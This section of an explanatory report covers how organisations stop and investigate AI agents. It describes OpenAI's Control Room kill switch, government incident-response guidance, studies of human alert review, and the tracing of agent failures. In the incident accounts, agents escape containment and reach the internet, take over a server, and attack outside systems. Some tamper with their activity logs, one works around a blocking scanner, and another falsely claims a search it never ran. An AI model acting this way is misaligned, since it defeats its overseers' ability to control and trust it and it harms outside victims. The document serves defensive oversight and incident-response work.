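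OpenAI's answer to this problem is a central stopping system, which it described in November in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It connects every research workload that generates output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and works in five steps:

1. A new job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the model is to act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
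2. When the job requests output, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. A researcher or a monitoring system can order Control Room to stop the job.
5. After that, the engine refuses the job's requests.

The advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on the job complying. If the agent's own software were faulty or under the agent's control, the engine would still not produce the next tool call.

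OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the delay arises because the system copes with the volume of requests by caching permissions for a short time instead of checking them afresh each time. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could therefore make seven more calls after the order. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

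The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to detect a problem or decide to stop. In September, when a model in training reached the internet, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Control Room could have ended the run within 19 minutes of the model's action if the reviewer had given the order at once, but it would have saved almost no time if staff had hesitated for just as long.

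Control Room also doesn't stop programs that are already running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after it loses its permission, although it can't get more output from the model. The system doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, so repair still depends on rollback.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applies to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest. This is sensible for a laboratory, where an outage delays experiments, but it would be harder to accept for an agent that handles emergency calls.

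CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed a false alarm. The central check also covers only the jobs that go through it. OpenAI says it constantly looks for models running outside the system, and the forgotten model version of 29 July shows that this search is needed.

### What other companies do

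A company that uses a supplier's agents usually doesn't run the model, so it can't install a check in the inference engine, but it can control what the agents can reach. Even that is hard if an agent uses an employee's account, because its activity then looks to security software like an authorised user doing an authorised task, as PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* explains.

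The security company CrowdStrike sells an AI Kill Switch for this situation. As with Control Room, a buyer would need to know the longest it can take to stop an agent after the order is given, and what can keep running afterwards. The buyer would also need to know how the product distinguishes an agent from the employee whose account it uses, since disabling the whole account would also stop the employee's work.

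PYMNTS also reports a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, from January 2026. It asked what happens when an agent steps outside its job:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Block the action automatically | 11% |
| Wait for a person to approve the action | 38% |
| Only log the action | 24% |

Waiting for approval can be as safe as blocking if the platform holds the action until someone approves it, so up to 49% may have a control that prevents harm. The 24% who only log actions can learn what happened only afterward, and only if someone reads the log. The remaining 27% fall into none of these groups.

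The survey recorded what respondents said about their companies' practices and did not test those practices. A respondent may believe that the company blocks such actions when the control covers only some of its agents, and a company can't block an action it doesn't recognise as out of bounds. The survey also predates all four incidents, which may have led some companies to reconsider their approach.

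### The government's advice on response and restart

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (the US government's term is "super intelligence", or SI) contains ten practices, from preparation to reporting.

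According to National Law Review, the document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator (here, the organisation running the agent) must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

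The takeover of OpenAI's server in June fits this definition, and it happened two weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed. It is less clear whether the police tip fits. No instruction ruled out using the form, but the definition includes implicit policies, and the document lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. Whether the tip qualifies then depends on whether it was "significant", and a company that judges this by outcome will tend to say it wasn't, because the tip went straight to spam.

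The advice on response is that the platform should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. It should also have a policy for shutting agents down when a control fails, a monitor stops working, or someone tampers with a monitor. Control Room follows the same principle when it refuses requests during its own outages.

Such a policy works only if the platform can detect when a monitor has failed. A lack of alerts could mean that the monitor is broken or that there was nothing to flag. The error that left calls to Anthropic's subagents unreviewed caused no visible outage, so it would not have triggered a shutdown policy. One remedy is to regularly send the monitor a test case that should raise an alert, and to treat a missing alert as a failure. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that test its controls in roughly this way.

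A hasty clean-up would destroy evidence that investigators need. The agencies recommend preserving the model, its intermediate versions and its environment, along with network logs and the actions that controls rejected. For example, OpenAI kept the server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. The link to Hugging Face came from files it had preserved from the agents' outside account. If responders had deleted that account's contents first, they could have stopped the agents without learning whom the agents had attacked.

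People should verify the main facts, and any model that helps with the investigation should come from a different family than the agent. The agent's own records need particular care, since Arora says that about one in five agents in the July incident tried to tamper with records of their activity. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately use. Both statements can be true, but the second is what matters for the investigation, and it depends on keeping the logs where agents can't change them.

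### Checking containment before a restart

The restart of 7 July shows what the agencies' advice on recovery is meant to prevent. Before agents run again, the organisation should:

- rebuild the model, software and settings from versions it has verified;
- repair or report the weaknesses that the agents exploited;
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work;
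- test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- record the decision to restart and the risk it is accepting.

Replaying the June incident would probably not have been enough, because the rebuilt server did resist the old attack and the agents got out through a weakness that nobody knew about. Testing the monitors and the shutdown mechanism would have been more useful, because they don't depend on predicting the next weakness. If a working monitor had paused the tests when an agent reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI would have had three days before the breach.

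Recovery is more complicated if the incident happened during training, because the model may have learned from it. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the July model. If a company contains the incident but continues training from the same version, the model keeps whatever it learned. Punishing the behaviour can also teach the model to hide it. The agencies therefore recommend designing recovery so that it neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

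After the September incident, OpenAI restarted its paused training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, The Insider reports. Without a connection, the models can't cause harm over the internet even if the repaired restriction fails, but they also can't train on tasks that need live internet access.

### Victims and hijacked agents

A TechRadar writer objects that the document addresses the laboratories and leaves out the organisations their agents harm. He writes that four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, though his own tally is probably over 80. About half of the incidents, he says, reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. To them the incident looks like an ordinary intrusion, and they have to investigate it without the agent's trajectory.

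Affected organisations may have lost their own records by the time they hear of an incident. If logs are kept for 90 days, which he describes as typical, Philadelphia's police would have had nine days left to secure theirs and the Medicare portal's operators six. In the Gemini case, the delay was four months, so the logs would already have been deleted.

According to the document, laboratories should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. This helps only after the laboratory has noticed the compromise. Under the same guidance, laboratories should also revoke the credentials they control, which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest.

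His second objection concerns agents that an attacker has hijacked. Under the document's definition, if planted text directs an agent to delete a database, the deletion counts as instructed and is therefore not a control incident. This makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departed from its task unprompted, because that problem and prompt injection have different remedies. But the responders who receive the alert don't yet know the cause, and they have to stop the agent either way. A company that adopts the definition should use it to classify incidents afterwards, not to decide which alerts deserve a response.

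He also argues that the document overlooks the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, because it covers monitoring only at the levels of the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap is real for any company that uses an agent on someone else's platform and can see little except what the agent's accounts do. NIST has said that it will address agent systems in later work.

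### What known incidents can't show

Most public information about the four cases comes from the companies whose agents caused them. These companies can be candid, as OpenAI is about the June alert, but they also decide where an incident begins and ends. Greenblatt's figure of 1,200 agents covers 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. That period leaves out the alert staff dismissed in June and the takeover of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

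The average detection delay among known incidents is also too short, because it leaves out incidents that haven't been discovered yet. A list published in October can include an incident from July only if it was discovered within about three months. The average may rise as companies search their old records, even if their monitoring is improving.

Quick successes are also missing from public incident reports, because when a platform blocks a deletion within a second, there is usually nothing to report and nobody outside to complain. The cases that become public are more likely to involve an outside victim, a long delay or a famous company, so they can't show what share of inappropriate actions platforms contain in time. Reports of near misses would help fill this gap if they recorded when the agent acted, when a person or system noticed, when the agent could do no more, and when those affected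 were told.

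## Studies of people who receive alerts and approve actions

The alert that OpenAI's staff received in June was correct, but they let the test continue. An alert or a request for approval prevents harm only if the person who receives it decides well and soon enough. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades, often in aviation, and more recent experiments have put people in charge of AI agents.

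### Watching instead of doing

When automation takes over routine work, the people who supervise it get less of the practice they need when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 in "Ironies of automation", as *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts. At the shop, an engineer who used to delete old tables herself would have known which ones the checkout depended on. After a year of leaving the job to the agent, she may have forgotten, and the few cases that reach her will be the ones the agent handled badly.

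Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested a problem related to Bainbridge's argument. Their participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that recommends decisions. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on) took longer to decide what to do. Participants who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people who only watch take in information passively.

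This suggests giving an operator some real decisions during a run, such as choosing which tables to delete, instead of only a log to watch. Clicking "approve" may not involve the operator enough. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one described long exchanges with an agent in which the user contributed little more than "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

People can also rely too much on automation while it is running. Complacency means monitoring it less closely because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means following its recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Friedman and colleagues studied doctors using a computerised diagnostic system and found that in 6% of cases the doctors abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong one.

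*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, draws on earlier experiments, including a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon (2007), to describe how reliable an aid must be to help. When the aid is more reliable than the person, the person does better with it than alone, but worse than if they had simply followed it. When its reliability falls below about 75%, people may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

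That figure can't serve as a target for a monitor of agents, because when inappropriate actions are rare, even a monitor that never raises an alert is right nearly all the time.

### What frequent false alarms do

Alarm fatigue is when people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, because too many are false or unimportant. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured part of this effect with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The student had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials.

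Some students had no help. The others had a spoken alarm that was either right in all 80 trials or wrong in 32 of them. Dixon and colleagues told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed by the alarm | Average response time to a failure when the alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (without an alarm) |
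| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |

Students with frequent false alarms took almost twice as long to respond as students with no alarm at all. They were still listening to the alarms, because they reported a failure after 93% of the true ones. Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge each time before they answered. Their checks were unreliable, since they also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms.

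They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent. This was irrational in a sense, because their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

The alarm in this experiment had a precision of 56%, compared with the 3.4% that Snowflake found when it reviewed its flagged sessions. The slowdown can therefore occur even when more than half of the alarms are correct. But the students faced a failure or a false alarm almost twice a minute, and someone who receives three alerts a day may respond differently.

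Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. They measured speed and accuracy, which give a missed failure no extra weight even when it would do far more harm than a false alarm, so their finding doesn't justify making a platform's monitor less sensitive across the board. A better use of the finding is to let the monitor pause agents freely but be much more selective about which alerts interrupt a person.

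### Security analysts

Analysts in security operations centres probably do the work that most resembles agent oversight. They review alarms about an organisation's computers and decide which ones indicate real attacks. Yang (2024) reports that the network monitor at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has more than 17,000 users, produced 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022. The centre's records contain 227 reports of real attacks over a much longer period, from 2002 to 2022.

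That is about 63,000 alerts a day, compared with about 11 real attacks a year. At one minute per alert, reading them all would take around 130 people working eight hours a day. Software has to discard or combine nearly all of the alerts before analysts see them, so the analysts' performance depends heavily on what it passes on.

Managing security alerts also wears people down. Yang cites a figure of 70% for those who say it affects them emotionally. In *99% False Positives*, a study of how analysts see false alarms, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) call for alarms that analysts can interpret and react to promptly. They expect such alarms to reduce "alarm burnout" and improve decisions. Because the study is qualitative, it explains what analysts find difficult better than it shows how many attacks they miss as a result.

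In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a security problem and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify their decisions correctly.

Whether 83% is impressive depends on how many of the alarms were false. If four in five were, dismissing every alarm would score 80%. The missing justifications are a problem regardless, because a colleague who takes over the case can't check a decision based on a hunch, and an investigator can't learn from it later. An experienced analyst may recognise a familiar pattern without being able to describe it, but that won't help much when an agent does something new.

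### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic has published data on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share is over 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions or more, according to the notes site jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

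These two trends are consistent. A user who is asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch approval off, they have to watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong. This saves a lot of clicking, but it can't prevent an action that takes less than a second.

The length of turns also makes them hard to watch. Half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly may miss the whole turn. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. One of the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

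The data don't show that users become better supervisors. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences, as Anthropic notes in text that The Greek Courier reposted in February 2026. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, so the experienced users were unusually heavy users. An interruption also doesn't mean that the agent was doing something wrong, since the user may only have wanted to add a detail.

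Interruptions are only one kind of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent and review the results afterwards. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### Noticing an agent's mistakes

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well that shortcut works. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming knowledge six short tasks each and a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and had a hidden error that passed the checks in the last two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

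Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Most of those who failed had made some effort:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden error | 71 |
| Checked it in some way beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
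| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two by less direct routes, such as reading through the code.)

The largest drop came between the second and third stages, where people checked the agent's work but not for any particular error. In one task, the agent had to work out a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the agent's error but didn't realise what it meant.

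Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A platform therefore gains little by asking an operator "Are you sure?" before an action. How thorough people thought they had been, compared with their own usual rating, was a better sign of whether they had missed something. Those who fixed the error spent longer on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

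A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came immediately after one that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds up, an operator is most likely to miss an inappropriate action after a run of good ones, and such runs are normal on a platform where inappropriate actions are rare.

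Feedback may have helped more. Participants saw how their solutions had performed after the first three tasks, and their success rate on hidden errors rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could account for some of the improvement. Telling operators how their past approvals turned out would take little effort and at least give them something to learn from.

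*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company could watch the agent work, take over the browser and read a description of every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three participants noticed the guess, and none of them got the right answer.

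Approving a plan in advance doesn't solve the problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, and could get involved in both planning and execution. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people easily misplaced their trust when a bad plan looked plausible.

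Most of these experiments test whether people notice a wrong result rather than an inappropriate action. People might catch the deletion of the shop's snapshots more easily than a subtle coding error, because nobody had mentioned snapshots. They would probably find the deletion of `checkout_test` harder to catch, since the name matches the request. Real operators also have to notice inappropriate actions while the agent is running. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to that situation with a "watch mode", in which people can observe, approve or veto an agent's actions on deceptive websites.

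### Whether explanations help

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found signs that explanations can help people spot mistakes, but can also make them more comfortable with whatever the agent did.

In their second study, 12 people judged answers the agent had already produced, using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text with citations linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

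People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The flowchart gave this impression because the sequence of steps could look sensible even when one step had gone badly. The specification gave people specific things to check and showed what the agent had failed to find. However, the evidence is weak because each summary came with different tasks and only two wrong answers. Participants also took longest with the specification.

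The third study put the best ideas into one interface and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. The counts below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
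| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface didn't help people catch any more errors. It may have saved them time, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. With the original display, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, which was a useful warning sign. That sign disappeared with the new interface, because people were about equally sure of both.

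A likely reason is that the interface repeated the agent's own account, so it couldn't reveal when that account was false. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the requirement still got a green tick. (The researchers prepared these annotations by hand, but deliberately followed the agent's claims.) Similarly, in the first study, a participant believed an agent's log that recorded adding three items to the basket for a pizza order, when the basket contained two.

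Participants did find errors by reading the list of assumptions, which included the agent's choice of which dog breed to look up and its guess that a family didn't live locally. Listing assumptions is useful because people can often judge them without redoing the agent's work. For example, the shop's engineer doesn't need to read any code to judge "Assumed that every table with 'test' in its name is disposable".

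People make poor use of information about how certain a monitor is. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. If signals were present half the time and the aid was not biased toward either answer, anyone who followed it would have been right about 93% of the time. Yet people working with the aid did poorly, and combined its information with their own much less efficiently than two people working together do. They mostly gave the aid too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

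Urgency is also separate from certainty, because it depends on how much harm is possible and how soon it would happen. If a platform combines the two into one score, the operator can't tell whether an alert is about a possible emergency or a minor problem that is almost certainly real.

### From trained operators to ordinary users

Pilots train for a particular type of aircraft, and nurses learn what the alarms on their ward usually mean. But people who use agents may have no training in supervision, and they may give the same agent very different tasks, such as handling a refund and working on a database. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

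Bainbridge was concerned about operators who lose a skill, but some people who oversee agents never had it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures could easily change. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An alert about the shop's database should therefore go to someone who knows the database, even if a colleague uses the agent far more often.

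The effect of false alarms probably carries over well to operators of AI agents, because it came from having to check each alarm, and operators have to do that too. The delay could be much longer for operators, because they may have to read through hundreds of tool calls, while Dixon and colleagues' students could check a gauge in a second or two.

In other respects, overseeing an agent is easier than flying a plane. An operator can usually pause the agent to work out what went wrong, which a pilot can't do in mid-air. The operator can then ask the person who set the task what she meant and a specialist about the action's effects.

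### What to know in the first minute

Even the participants who caught a wrong answer in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study needed about four minutes on average, for a single finished answer and with nothing at stake. An operator who has just received an alert can't properly judge the agent's work in one minute. She can decide whether to stop it, though, and a pause that costs little doesn't require much certainty. For that decision she needs to know:

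- what the agent has done or is about to do, and to which data, account or person;
- whether it is still running, and what will become impossible to undo if she does nothing;
- what the user asked for, and what the agent assumed beyond that;
- at least one relevant fact that doesn't come from the agent;
- what the monitor hasn't been able to check.

She needs the first two items to judge urgency, and she can't be expected to know them if she wasn't watching the run. The third helps her spot overreach without reading the trajectory. The fourth helps her avoid accepting an explanation just because it sounds plausible. The last is included because participants in the experiments assumed that passing checks proved more than they had tested.

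If the engineer at the shop received the alert "Possible policy violation, 87% confidence", she would have to read the log while the agent kept running. She could act immediately if she learned from the alert that the agent had deleted `checkout_test`, which held a customer order placed a minute earlier, that the request mentioned only old test tables, and that the agent was about to delete the snapshots. She still wouldn't know why the agent had deleted the table, but pausing the agent would keep the snapshots intact and give her time to find out.

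## Records and alerts that let people act and find the cause

With the agent paused, the engineer at the shop has time to find out why it deleted `checkout_test`. Running the task again may not help, because the agent could behave differently. She has to rely on the trace, which contains only what someone decided in advance to record. Fortuna (2026), in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, writes that many teams can't say with confidence why an agent took a particular action when it did.

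### What a trace must contain

A log entry that reads only "`checkout_test` deleted" fits every possible cause. The agent may have misread the instruction, exceeded its authority, followed planted text or used a connection that pointed to the wrong server. To tell these apart, the engineer needs several kinds of record:

| Record | At the shop | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task and authority | Her request, the standing instructions, and any approvals or withdrawals | Whether the agent did more than she asked |
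| Versions | The model and its settings, the agent software and the tool descriptions | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
| Inputs and their origin | The list of table names, each table's description, and who last edited it | Whether planted text influenced the agent |
| Tool calls | Each full command, the server that received it, and the result | What the agent actually did, and where |
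| Refused attempts | Calls that an inline check or the database rejected | Whether the agent looked for a way round a limit |
| Identities | The run, the engineer, and the account and key that the agent used | Who is responsible, and which key to cancel |
| Times | When the agent requested each call and when it took effect | The order of events |
| Earlier state | Each table's row count, last write and latest snapshot | What the shop lost, and how to restore it |

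The trace should include refused attempts, even though they changed nothing. One of OpenAI's agents worked around a scanner that had blocked it. The blocked call explains the agent's later steps, but a log of only successful actions would have left it out.

These records are rarely kept in one place. The prompts may be with the model's supplier, the tool calls in the agent software, the list of commands in the database, and the history of snapshots with a cloud company. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge for monitoring, and cite earlier research that found developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information.

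Staff can try to match the separate logs by time, but they may get the order of events wrong if the clocks disagree. Suppose an agent carries out a deletion at 14:03 and someone approves it only at 14:04. If the approval system's clock is two minutes slow, its log will show the approval at 14:02, and the unauthorised deletion will look authorised. It is safer to give every tool call an identifier and pass it along with the command, so that the approval, the call and the database entry all include it.

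### Checking the agent's explanation

Most trajectories include the agent's own explanation of what it is doing, which is the easiest part to read but can be wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. An investigator who read the explanation and skipped the code would think that a search had taken place.

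Each claim in the explanation should therefore have a matching event elsewhere in the trace. If the shop's agent wrote "I confirmed that these tables are unused", the trace should contain a query for the most recent writes to those tables. If the trace contains only a query for the tables' names, the agent didn't check whether they were in use.

The explanation is still worth keeping because it can suggest where to look. If the agent wrote that tables with "test" in their names are disposable, the engineer has a plausible cause to check against the calls.

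A prompt injection is harder to trace because, as Fortuna points out, it can change the agent's decision before the agent calls any tool. The tool call may then look ordinary, and the agent's stated reason may not mention the injected text. The evidence is in what the agent read, so a platform that stores only tool calls will lose it.

The agent must also be unable to change the records. Even without bad intent, an agent might delete them. If the shop kept its logs in the same database under the name `test_audit`, the agent could have deleted them along with everything else. In July's attack on Hugging Face, some agents deliberately tried to tamper with records of their activity. The software that executes the calls should write the trace to a machine that the agent's keys can't access, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them.

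A platform can also make tampering visible by linking the entries. Let H be a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, such that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. The fingerprint for entry eₜ also covers the previous fingerprint:

fₜ = H(fₜ₋₁, eₜ)

If someone alters an entry in the record, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder could recalculate them all, so the platform should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system. This method reveals that someone has changed the record since the last copy matched, but it can't recover the original text or detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

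### When a replay doesn't reproduce the failure

According to Microsoft's guidance, responders to a conventional incident replay what happened, find the defect and patch it. They can prove that the fix works because the same input produces the same bad output. A language model, however, may respond differently to the same prompt the next day. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise warns that traditional incident response assumes that systems behave predictably and that evidence is in familiar places such as system logs and disk images.

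One clean run after a fix is therefore weak evidence that it worked. Suppose the shop's agent would delete a live table in 20% of runs like this one. If the engineer's fix did nothing, the next run would still be clean 80% of the time. She would need 14 clean runs in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. For a fault that appears in 1% of runs, she would need about 300. Microsoft recommends sustained testing under varied conditions for this reason.

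She can learn more from each attempt by starting just before the mistake. Using a copy of the database, she runs the model 100 times with the exact prompt it had before it requested the deletion. If it requests the deletion 30 times, but only twice in another 100 runs when she adds the time of the latest customer order, then not having that information probably contributed to the mistake. A single replay of each version couldn't show this.

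The method works only if the trace contains the complete prompt, the tool results, and the model's version and settings. In an abstract published by NIST (2026) for an event on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity calls for a "reproducibility envelope" captured before an incident. He writes that forensic work on agents collapses without one. Even with a complete envelope, the shop can't replay a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

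### Locating the cause in a long trace

A complete trace can support several explanations of the same failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, because doing so confuses where someone noticed the problem with what caused it. At the shop, the last visible error is that the checkout page can't find its table.

Finding the step responsible for a failure is called failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They built Who&When, a collection of failures from systems in which several agents answer research questions together, and asked the model to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Who&When later served as an outside test for AgentForesight.

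That step is the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the later steps changed to match. AgentForesight's own test uses the same definition.

People find this difficult too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed these until they agreed. They worked from the logs and sometimes visited the websites an agent had used. The "correct" answers in this test are therefore expert judgements about what would have happened.

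The researchers tried three ways of reading a log with GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The averages below give equal weight to automatically designed and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the research question:

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
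| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% figures come from different methods, though people often quote them together as the results of the best method. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than chance at naming the step. Zhang and colleagues think the model needs the whole conversation to compare the agents, but is poor at finding one detail in a long text.

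The task was much harder on longer runs, and accuracy for the exact step fell to nearly zero on the hand-built system's longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps. An approximate location can still be useful. Across all the hand-built system's runs, the method that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which would leave an investigator with 11 steps to read.

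The methods were also more useful across many incidents than for any single one. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in the hand-built system. A company could reasonably use such results to decide which agent to improve next, even though it shouldn't trust the diagnosis of any single incident.

TRAIL tests a broader task, in which a model has to find and classify each error in a trace. Its 148 traces record agents doing web research or fixing software, and they contain 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested in 2025, got both the location and type right for 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the software traces. Three of the models couldn't process the longest traces.

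Reviewers changed the labels on only about 5% of the recorded operations they checked, which Deshpande and colleagues report as high agreement between annotators. This figure doesn't measure how often two people working separately would mark the same errors, because the reviewers were revising existing labels and most operations contained no error to disagree about.

Newer detectors have done better on their own tests. AgentForesight and TrajAD's trained model each located more than half of the errors, but researchers had planted many of those errors. AgentForesight's reported score on Who&When also may not cover every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, from August 2026, still relies on the 2025 Who&When scores.

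Some software also writes the investigation report. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a team of agents that condenses long traces, diagnoses the problem and makes recommendations. The quality of the analysis may depend on the underlying language model, according to the paper. Readers should check the report against the trace, since a clear explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

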